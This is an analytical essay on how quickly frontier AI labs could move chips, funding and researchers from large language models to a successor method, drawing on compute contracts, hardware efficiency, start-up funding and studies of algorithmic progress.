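However, if LLM scaling had stopped because of poor returns, labs might also be buying fewer chips. If their fleets grew by 30% a year, new chips would make up less than a quarter of the total after a year, and any more chips the new method needed would have to come from LLM research.

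Compute that serves customers is harder to move, more because of the income it brings in than because of contracts. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, equal to four months' revenue at the rate of the first half of the year. It could honour those contracts and turn away its other customers, but it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute, and it uses that income to fund its research.

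Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers are far larger. An amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Trying a new method on the same chips therefore costs little, because the capacity would otherwise stand idle, but adopting a method that needs different chips would be expensive. Epoch AI reports that about $35 billion of debt in Anthropic's build-out is for one kind of chip, Google's TPU.

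A few agreements are easier to end. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 until May 2029, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could use that clause to move its money to other chips, but SpaceX could also use it to take the capacity back.

### Which methods suit today's chips?

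Nearly all AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, are built to multiply matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Like transformers, convolutional networks, recurrent networks, diffusion models and JEPAs spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, so they run well on the same machines. Some chips have extra features for transformers, such as low-precision arithmetic that works well enough for them, and a method that couldn't use these features would lose some speed. A narrower class of chip, such as the one the start-up Etched announced in 2024, runs only transformers.

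Methods that don't consist mainly of matrix multiplication run much less efficiently, usually because the chip can't fetch data from memory fast enough. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but can fetch only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory. To run at full speed, it has to do about 300 operations on each byte it fetches. Matrix multiplication allows this because the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to many tokens. A different algorithm might jump around a large store of knowledge, fetching a two-byte number, doing one multiplication and one addition with it, and moving on. That is one operation per byte, so the chip would run at about 0.3% of its peak speed. The true figure would be even lower, because chips read memory in blocks and most of each block would go unused.

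Constant weight updates lead to the same problem. A company that serves an LLM keeps one set of weights on a group of chips and runs many customers' requests through it together. If each customer's copy kept learning from its own work, the chips would have to fetch different weights for each customer. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, so a single customer's copy would fill the memory of 25 H100s. Developers can avoid most of this by freezing the main weights and updating only a small added set, but it is unknown whether such a small set could hold years of learning.

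Spiking neurons imitate the brain more closely. They are inactive most of the time and send brief pulses when their input crosses a threshold. If 1% of them fire at any moment, a suitable chip could skip 99% of the work, whereas a GPU would normally still multiply the zeros from the inactive neurons. Such chips exist only on a small scale. Intel's 2024 research machine, Hala Point, has about 1.15 billion artificial neurons, compared with more than 85 billion neurons in a human brain.

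### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where the available tools decide which ideas win. Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable mechanical computer designed in 1837. Babbage couldn't get parts made precisely enough, and engineers had to rediscover the main principles a century later, when they had electronics to try them on. Companies and universities also built chips for neural networks around 1990, but there was no mass market to pay for improving them, and the chips soon disappeared.

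General-purpose processors ran every method at a similar, slow speed. Chips that are very good at matrix multiplication run the methods that use it much faster than those that don't. Hooker gives the example of pruning, in which researchers delete unimportant weights from anywhere in a network. This makes the network much smaller, but in 2020 most chips still couldn't exploit the scattered gaps.

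*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI and suggests that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion. This is a poor example, since diffusion language models are usually transformers and Google DeepMind's already generates text very quickly on existing hardware. Methods that existing chips really have held back are hard to identify, because a student who tries an algorithm that runs at 0.3% of peak speed probably gives up within a month, and nobody hears about the attempt.

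Researchers test methods on the chips they have, so a method that has produced impressive results very likely suits those chips, and moving it to large scale would be quick. But researchers may already have passed over better ideas that did not suit those chips, which would lengthen the search for the next paradigm. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) suggests that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, to help create a market for them. GPU makers have responded to such demand from deep learning, but only after deep learning had become commercially important.

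A poor fit between a new method and existing chips also matters less when chips are plentiful. The table shows how long the earlier runs would take if a method used the hardware 10 or 100 times less efficiently.

| Share of peak speed | 3 × 10²³ FLOP on 100,000 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips | 10²⁶ FLOP on 1.1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 hours | 29 days | 3 days |
| 4% | 21 hours | 9.5 months | 26 days |
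| 0.4% | 9 days | 8 years | 9 months |

As long as the capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months, a tenfold loss of efficiency from running a new method on existing chips puts a lab about two years behind, and a hundredfold loss nearly four. Designing a new chip and filling a data centre with it takes more than two years, so a lab would probably accept a tenfold loss and begin at once, and would wait for new chips only if the loss were closer to a hundredfold. If Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics card may be enough for a brain-like algorithm, even a hundredfold loss would hardly matter.

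### Software, data and simulators

Software can hold back a method even when the chips could run it well. Hooker points out that AI researchers into the 1990s mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Neural networks had no convenient language until Matlab in 1992 and no good dedicated tools until the 2000s.

Today a researcher can write almost any network in a few lines of Python, but making it fast requires kernels, which are small programs written for one operation on one kind of chip. Good kernels were slow to arrive even for attention, the most heavily used operation in AI. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022, and the best attention kernel at first reached only about 35% of the chip's peak speed. FlashAttention-3, which reached 75%, came out in July 2024.

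Moving to a new method is harder for a developer that uses more than one make of chip. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training partly because of this. Anthropic can move work between Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia and AMD chips, but the software that assigns the work took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Much of that software should carry over to a new method, because scheduling jobs and recovering from broken chips don't depend on what the network is learning.

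AI is making this work much faster. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI is also well suited to rewriting kernels, because a computer can automatically check whether a new version gives the right answer and how long it takes to run. Developing a good kernel may already take less than two years.

Data is slower to change. The labs have spent years collecting and filtering text, and little of that helps a system that has to learn from actions and their results. V-JEPA 2's developers, for example, had less than 62 hours of robot recordings. More money would buy more robots, but someone would still have to operate them.

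A good enough simulator can supply such experience faster than the real world. If the human lifetime of computation corresponds to 30 years of experience, the example cluster gets through it in two hours. To keep up, the simulator would have to supply experience about 126,000 times faster than real time. No single simulated life will run at that speed, so thousands of copies would have to learn in parallel and pool what they learned. This works for games and robot hands, but nobody has a realistic enough simulator for running a business or a research group. In the real world, if projects take six months to succeed or fail, a system can learn from the results only twice a year, however many chips it has.

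Simulations also use compute that could otherwise go to training. Genewein and colleagues think a large part of the effective compute added over the next decade might go to AI research or to large simulations that generate data. Many of these simulations run on ordinary processors, which AI data centres have in much smaller numbers, so the expensive AI chips may sit idle until the simulations finish.

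### How long the move would take

The ranges below are rough judgements. They cover the time from when a lab decides to back a method that has already worked at small scale to when the lab finishes a first run of around 10²⁶ FLOP with it.

| What the method needs | Delay | Where most of the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips and mostly existing software | 3 to 12 months | Experiments at increasing scale, then a run of one to three months |
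| New software, data or simulators | 1 to 3 years | Collecting experience or building realistic simulators |
| New chips | 4 to 7 years | Design, manufacture and installation, then the same experiments |

If a new method fits existing chips, Alexander is about right that computing power could be moved to it "quickly". The lower end of the estimate assumes that the lab has spare capacity and that most experiments succeed. Taking less than three months would be hard, because the final run alone takes about one month in the example and the lab would need at least a few rounds of tests first.

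Delays for methods that need new software range widely because the work varies so much. If a method lacks only fast kernels, AI programmers might write them quickly enough that the delay is close to that of a method that needs nothing new. If it has to learn open-ended work from experience, it would need a simulator that nobody knows how to build. Building one could easily take longer than three years, and would be as much a part of finding the new paradigm as of moving computing power to it.

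New chips take two to three years to develop and cost $30 million to $80 million, according to 2019 figures that Hooker cites. Advanced chips cost more now, but even several times that amount would be small compared with Anthropic's $8.9 billion for half a year of compute. Time is the main obstacle, because after the design is finished, a lab needs at least a year for manufacture and installation and perhaps another for software and experiments. A mistake in the first version can add a year or more. Chips based on new materials would take 10 to 20 years. In the meantime, a lab could run the new method on its existing chips, even if they ran it less efficiently, and learn a good deal about it well before the new chips arrived.

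Most of the known candidates are near the top of the table. Hybrids, diffusion models and JEPAs need no new hardware. Simulators would hold up agents that learn mainly from experience. Moving to a cortex-like algorithm could take anywhere from a few months to many years, and nobody can narrow that range until somebody has the algorithm.

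## Would researchers and money move to a new method?

A lab has to decide to back a new method before it can move chips to it, and the decision could take longer than the move. As long as LLMs keep improving, a frontier lab has little reason to invest heavily in a replacement. Outside investors have begun to fund alternatives, but the sums are small compared with spending on LLM development, and the funding could disappear in a downturn.

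### Why labs wait

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that he expects frontier labs to avoid risky replacements for LLMs until scaling stalls, and then to spend only a few months trying the proposals they already have. He reasons that new paradigms have historically been useful once the old one could no longer turn scale into results efficiently, and that LLMs still can.

A lab might wait for a rival to try a new method first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can spend $1 billion on a method with a 2% chance of working, and that success would be worth $100 billion. The expected value is $2 billion, twice the cost, so the method is worth trying. But if rivals can copy it within months, as DeepSeek did with o1, success may be worth only $20 billion. The expected value then falls to $400 million, less than the cost, and the lab does better to spend the $1 billion on its next LLM and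 copy whoever takes the risk. If every lab reasons this way, none will try the new method until LLMs stop being profitable.

The history fits Alexander's account only in part. In image recognition, the older methods had stalled. Their best error rate in the ImageNet contest was 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, when AlexNet won. But the transformer replaced recurrent networks that were still improving, and OpenAI developed o1 while it was still training bigger base models. Labs seem willing to try a new method before the old one stalls if a small test can show that it works, or if it adds to a model they already have.

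A few months also looks too short for a lab to accept that its method has reached a limit. When its pretraining loss stalled after GPT-4, OpenAI did more reinforcement learning and eventually got pretraining to work better. It kept the transformer and text prediction, and that turned out well. Managers who remember this will probably spend a year or more trying to fix the next stall before they look for a new method, even if that stall is a real limit.

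### How big a test would it take?

Genewein and colleagues also warn that people may recognise a new paradigm only at a sufficient scale, and that getting there would take a lot of extra work and investment, possibly with software and chips that don't suit the new method. Labs could then try every proposal for a few months, as Alexander expects, and still drop the right one because it looked unimpressive.

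How much this matters depends on the scale required. The table uses the earlier assumptions that chips run at 40% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour, and that final training runs account for 9.6% of a research programme's compute cost.

| Compute at which the advantage becomes clear | Cost of the final run | Cost of the whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | $0.3 million to $0.6 million | $3 million to $7 million |
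| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | $21 million to $42 million | $220 million to $430 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $104 million to $208 million | $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1 billion to $2.1 billion | $11 billion to $22 billion |

A small start-up could pay for a programme at GPT-3's scale, and a start-up with a billion dollars could pay for one at GPT-4's. Almost no one except frontier labs and technology giants could afford one at 10²⁷ FLOP. A method that used existing chips ten times less efficiently would cost ten times as much at every scale.

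GPT-3's training run, which showed how much transformers could do, would now cost less than a million dollars. If about that much compute is enough to show that a new method works, the frontier labs' caution hardly matters, because many others can pay for the test. But the method would be compared with LLMs trained with hundreds of times as much compute as GPT-3. If it looks worse than those LLMs until it is trained with nearly as much compute, only the frontier labs, which have a reason to wait, could discover how good it is.

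### Who is paying for alternatives?

Several prominent researchers have left large companies to work on alternatives to scaling large language models. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years, and his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Tech Times. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which hopes to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that four of the six cofounders came from DeepMind, including three who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Another group of DeepMind researchers, who had worked on the world model Genie, founded Emulate. In September it was in talks to raise up to $700 million, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026).

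Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has far more money. It had raised $7 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026, according to data from the market research firm PitchBook cited in 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026). The article also cites press reports that Nvidia put in $5 billion. According to the same article, 33 people on LinkedIn listed SSI as their employer.

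Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks AI is returning to research, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). But he is still buying compute, and his company, SSI, expects Nvidia's investment to let it expand its computing power tenfold within 12 months, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*.

World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded in 2024, has gone furthest commercially. It has released Atlas to developers, according to *Jensen Huang's Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's IPO* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026). In September the company announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD, where Li will become chief scientist (World Labs, 2026).

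| Company | Money raised | Stated method | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | Undisclosed | None by late August 2026 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Reinforcement learning | None known |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | World models (JEPA) | None by June 2026 |
| Emulate | Up to $700 million under discussion | World models | None known |
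| World Labs | Joining AMD for an undisclosed price | Generative world models | Marble and Atlas |

Without World Labs, the total is between $9 billion and $15 billion, depending on whether it includes Nvidia's reported investment and the money Emulate was seeking. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the total would cover Anthropic's compute for three to four and a half months.

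Even this may exaggerate the support for alternatives, because about four-fifths of the money is SSI's. By late August SSI had published no research, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) expected its first product to be an LLM. Without SSI, the total is $2 billion to $3 billion, less than Anthropic spends in a month.

However, small teams that don't serve customers can do a lot of research with the money they raise. In June, AMI Labs had about a dozen staff and had raised roughly $86 million per person. By the figures in the earlier table, AMI Labs and Ineffable could each pay for the compute of two to four programmes at GPT-4's scale, before salaries. The shortage of money is serious only if showing that a method works takes more than about 10²⁶ FLOP.

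### Exploratory research inside the labs

Frontier labs don't say how much they spend on possible successors, but their published work suggests that they fund many small projects. Google has produced a text diffusion model, the Genie world models and several approaches to continual learning. Meta's final training run for V-JEPA 2 took about 61,000 chip-hours, which would cost on the order of $100,000 at rental prices. Experiments and salaries would have cost more, but the final run was tiny for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. This supports Alexander's view that large companies won't risk much on replacements.

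Funding much larger tests would take only a small change in priorities. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D in the first half of 2026. One per cent of that is $97 million, enough for at least two final training runs at GPT-4's scale.

Companies can also hedge by backing outside labs. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested in SSI's $2 billion funding round in 2025, and SSI then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). Google also rents Nvidia chips to Ineffable, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026). These arrangements let Google profit from a competitor's success without taking its own researchers off Gemini, but they may not give it access to the competitor's methods.

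### Would a plateau make research cheaper?

If LLMs stopped improving, the chips, data centres and trained people would still be there, and might cost much less to use. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Companies can't easily get out of such contracts, so they would probably build much of the capacity even if demand for LLMs was lower than expected.

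Much of this spending isn't tied to LLMs. Buildings and power supplies suit any method that runs in a data centre. If chips last about five years, a 30-year lease covers six generations of them, and the later generations could use a different kind of chip.

Too much capacity could cut the rent for an H100 by 80% or more from the present $1.50 to $3 an hour. The chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. Staff and repairs add to that, but an owner who has already paid for the chip would still rather rent it out for 20 or 30 cents an hour than switch it off. At 30 cents, a research programme at GPT-4's scale would cost about $43 million in compute instead of $220 million or more.

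Better hardware would lower costs further. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, the compute cost of a fixed AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. Better chips would cut it about 1.5-fold and better algorithms about threefold. Only the gain from chips would be sure to carry over to a new method, because many of the algorithmic savings are specific to LLMs. But chipmakers would have less money to improve their products if sales slumped.

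### Or would the money disappear?

Cheaper chips would let researchers use more compute only if chip rents fell by a larger percentage than funding. If funding fell by half and rents by 80%, researchers could use two and a half times as much compute as before. If funding fell by 80% and rents by half, they could use only 40% as much.

The second outcome is plausible because the LLM boom pays for much of the work on alternatives. Nvidia, SSI's largest reported backer, makes most of its money from chips for AI data centres. World Labs has agreed to join AMD, which also sells these chips. Venture capital firms that lost heavily on LLM companies would find it harder to raise another fund for AI of any kind. Support can also depend on individuals. Jensen Huang announced the investment in SSI as Nvidia's chief executive, and he has since resigned.

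A plateau would put the LLM companies under pressure. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of computing obligations falling due in the year after September 2026, while its revenue in the first half of 2026 ran at about $32 billion a year. Revenue has probably risen a good deal since, but it must keep rising just to pay for the capacity Anthropic has ordered. A plateau would also let cheaper competitors catch up and force prices down. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon have other profitable businesses and could keep funding research for longer, but even they have less spare cash than they used to. The AI build-out has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

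Past collapses in AI funding have lasted for years. The British government withdrew most of its support after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and didn't restore it on a large scale until 1983, in response to Japan's fifth-generation computer project. The cuts didn't stop the research, but they drove a leading researcher out of Britain. Geoffrey Hinton, who took a doctorate in Edinburgh in the 1970s, struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to California. There he worked on backpropagation with David Rumelhart, and their 1986 paper with Ronald Williams made the method popular.

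The American collapse of the late 1980s hit expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, and the specialised computers that ran them. Neural networks were attracting new interest at the time, and the US military's research agency, DARPA, began a programme to fund them even as it cut its spending on symbolic AI. Money can therefore move to a rival approach during a collapse, although neural networks needed more than 20 years of hardware improvements to become the dominant method.

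Another collapse in AI funding would leave plenty of hardware behind, so another decade of stalled research seems unlikely. Two or three years of reduced funding are more plausible, especially for methods that need the largest training runs. Much depends on why scaling stopped. If LLMs stopped improving but remained profitable, their owners could use the revenue to fund research into new methods, but if customers had stopped paying for LLMs, funding for every approach would shrink.

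### Would the people have the right skills?

Most of the people a new method would need already work in AI. Any method needs people who can run training across thousands of chips, write fast kernels, work out why a run failed and design tests that models can't pass through shortcuts. Knowledge specific to LLMs, such as which text to collect or how the loss should fall, would be less useful.

Researchers have changed methods quickly before. The ImageNet contest had one deep learning entry in 2012, and by 2014 almost every entry used deep learning, although many entrants had built their careers on older techniques. Some researchers are already moving away from LLMs. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying them when he left Brown University and founded Overworld, a small company that builds world models for video games. He felt fundamental research on LLMs was over and only applications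 were left, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

Far fewer people would have experience with the new method itself, perhaps only a few dozen at first. A large lab could gain that experience by buying a start-up. World Labs signed its agreement with AMD in late September 2026 and expected to complete it by the end of the year, so a purchase can take about three months. The price would not be an obstacle either. Investors valued AMI Labs at about $4.5 billion, including their investment, and Ineffable at $5 billion. Each valuation is about half of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. The founders might refuse to sell, though. Sutskever reportedly turned down an offer from Meta in 2025.

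### Could secrecy slow a discovery down?

OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, and DeepSeek still matched it within about four months. But OpenAI sold access to o1, so competitors could see what it did, and OpenAI had told them that it used reinforcement learning. A lab that kept a new kind of model for its own use would reveal much less to competitors.

The transformer spread quickly because Google published the design. OpenAI released GPT-1, which was based on it, a year later. If Google had kept it secret, Google could not have learned from OpenAI's experiments what large transformers could do.

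Today's alternatives vary in how open they are. LeCun's collaborators publish their work on JEPA, and AMI Labs seems to be more secretive about its products than its science. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes AMI Labs as unwilling to discuss its commercial plans. SSI published nothing in its first two years, but it showed Nvidia some of its research before Nvidia invested, so a company can evidently raise money while keeping its research from the public.

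Employees also carry ideas to new jobs. Kahn describes a wave of researchers leaving Google DeepMind for rivals and start-ups. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce such bans, so a secret might last only a few months there.

Secrecy would delay progress most early on, while a method still needed many improvements and only one small team was working on them. Once a frontier lab had adopted the method, secrecy might keep its competitors behind for a year without delaying the first AGI much.

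## Would computing power or new ideas hold progress back?

A lab can move its chips to a successor to LLMs only after somebody has found one, and finding one may also take chips. If good ideas can be recognised only in very large experiments, slower growth in compute will slow the search too. But if nobody has had the right idea yet, more data centres may not help find it. LLMs offer some evidence, because several groups have tried to work out which improvements made training them more efficient and how much compute each one needed before it helped.

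### Fewer good ideas than the trend suggests

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They got this figure by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published results, so they couldn't tell which methods were responsible. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

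They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁷, the gain is fivefold. They began with ablations on a tiny model of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with its predecessor and measuring how much worse the model became. Going back from AdamW, a standard training algorithm, to plain stochastic gradient descent raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Moving normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, back to its original place had the same effect. The current way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44, a newer activation function 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule less than 1.05.

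Multiplying even these modest gains overstates their combined effect. The separate savings from four of the newer components multiply to a factor of 3.43, but a transformer with all four older parts needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Replacing one part at a time exaggerates how much each part matters. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

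All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of about 7.9-fold at this scale. They then multiplied this by other researchers' estimates for three things they hadn't tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was 76-fold, 290 times too small.

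Training models of different sizes revealed most of the missing factor. The reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the older parts, and 0.067 for an LSTM. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer therefore accounted for most of the change in slope, and the newer components added little. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, taken as the 2023 frontier, gives a factor of 352 for the switch to the transformer alone.

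The other scale-dependent improvement corrected a mistake. Under the rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, a lab with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2-fold each. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from this change, known as the Chinchilla correction, at 3.7-fold in 2023. With 2.6-fold for everything else, the total gain is roughly 3,400-fold. The paper's abstract gives 6,930, but the components in its text multiply to the lower figure. Measured in logarithms, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of this total gain. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained.

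The exact total is unreliable. Epoch AI objects that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extending a line by about five orders of magnitude. In the paper's sensitivity test, a 25% error in the gap between the two exponents could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the line fixed to the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because few people have studied how to tune them at scale. But the two large changes account for most of the gain in every version of the test.

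Measured efficiency can keep rising without new ideas, as models get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if labs had only trained bigger mixture-of-experts transformers each year, efficiency would have seemed to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. It wouldn't have improved at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because they assume that mixture-of-experts gives the same twofold gain over one at every size.

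### How much was better data?

Byrnes builds on these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which sorts progress into five kinds. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have probably brought less than a tenfold efficiency gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Methods for handling long documents matter a lot, but their effect is hard to quantify. Tuning software to particular chips saves money, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. The fourth kind is better data, and the fifth is changes such as RLVR and image input, which let models do new things and can't be measured as efficiency gains.

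Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2's score on a set of tests for $73. OpenAI had spent roughly $43,000 on GPT-2 seven years earlier, about 600 times as much. Byrnes guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8, cheaper hardware for 6, better learning algorithms for 5 and software tuning for 2.5, but stresses that these are an outsider's rough figures.

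Beren Millidge, whose argument both Byrnes and Epoch AI discuss, attributes even more of the progress to better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter them heavily, pay experts to write examples, and have large models generate text aimed at the skills they want. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs. The two models are almost six years apart, so at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain a year, the later one should be a million times more efficient, and changes to the network can't easily explain a gain that large.

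The most direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), used small models. It took one published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and the newest recipe had the same effect as 3.7 times. Changing both was equivalent to 15 times the compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, so these gains didn't fully multiply either. The balance between data and recipes may be different in large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, and that better recipes mainly made it possible to do huge training runs without them breaking down.

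This matters for a successor because data improvements wouldn't all carry over. A system that learned from acting in the world would gain little from nine years of work on filtering web pages. This also makes the usual estimates of progress in methods look too high if compute grows slowly. Byrnes points out that the threefold yearly gain behind the 7.5-month halving time is a fall in the cost of running models, which comes mostly from training small models to imitate large ones. If learning algorithms improved by only 30% a year and chips got 30% cheaper each year, effective compute would take about 4.4 years to grow tenfold after spending levelled off, compared with 20 months if methods improved threefold a year. Better data would shorten the wait, but it's unclear by how much.

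### An idea that looks bad in every cheap test

Scale dependence can hide a good method as well as magnify it. Let *c* be compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. Suppose that the old method's reducible loss is c^(−0.05) and the new one's is 1.1·c^(−0.06). The new method starts 10% behind but has a slightly steeper slope. The two are equal when

c^0.01 = 1.1, so c = 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800

which is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To find what the new method is worth at any other scale, set the old method's loss at compute c′ equal to the new one's at *c*. This gives

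c′/c = 1.1^(−20) · c^0.2 ≈ 0.149 · c^0.2

The table applies the formula, with the cost of each run at the same chip prices and utilisation as before.

| Training compute | Cost of one run | New method's loss compared with the old | Old-method compute it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | $100 to $200 | 10% higher | 0.15 times |
| 10²² FLOP | $10,000 to $21,000 | 5% higher | 0.37 times |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1 million to $2.1 million | 0.3% higher | 0.94 times |
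| 10²⁶ FLOP | $104 million to $208 million | 4% lower | 2.35 times |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | $10 billion to $21 billion | 9% lower | 5.9 times |

A university group with $20,000 would find that the new method wastes almost two-thirds of its compute, and would drop it. A frontier lab could easily pay $1.4 million to $2.9 million for a run at the crossing point, but it couldn't do that for every idea that loses at 10²² FLOP. Testing a thousand such ideas would cost up to $2.9 billion, and even the good one would only match the existing method at the crossing point.

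Researchers can get around this by tracking how the gap changes. It shrinks from 10% to 5% between the two smallest tests, and they could extend that trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart to predict where the new method overtakes the old one. But small measurement errors change the prediction greatly. If the researchers get the first gap right but measure the new method's loss 1% too high in the second test, they will predict a crossing at 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they measure it 1% too low, they will predict 2.5 × 10²³.

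Small tests can be much more informative than they usually are if researchers try enough settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found regular scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. Most researchers miss these laws because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues could fit an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings at each size, but couldn't see a reliable one with 4 or 16. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, so someone who tests a new idea with four random combinations has a 28% chance of seeing roughly how well it can perform. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% of the combinations came close, which raises that chance to 73%.

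Using this approach, Lourie and colleagues found from small models that, as models grow, normalisation works better before each layer than after it, a question the field had taken years to settle. But they warn against trusting precise extrapolations, because small errors compound. Their method also compares models on the same data, so it provides little evidence about a successor that learns from something else.

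It is unclear how often scaling curves cross. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changing the network or the data changes the coefficients of a scaling law but not its exponents. If so, a network that does worse in a fair small test will also do worse at larger scales, and small tests are enough. The LSTM's shallower slope is evidence against this, as are the experiments in Ramani and Jain (2026), *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, where a better training algorithm raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.31. But those experiments used a simplified mathematical model of a network, and the advantage may fade in real LLMs.

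Small-scale tests often make bad ideas look good, too. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale. A lab that trusted these tests would therefore discard some good ideas and waste money on some bad ones.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) concludes that if improvements are mostly scale-dependent, each increase in compute makes new ones available and easier to spot. With today's compute, a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM, so somebody would have noticed the transformer by now even if Google hadn't. RLVR may also depend on scale, since it needs a model that already succeeds sometimes and would probably have done little for GPT-2.

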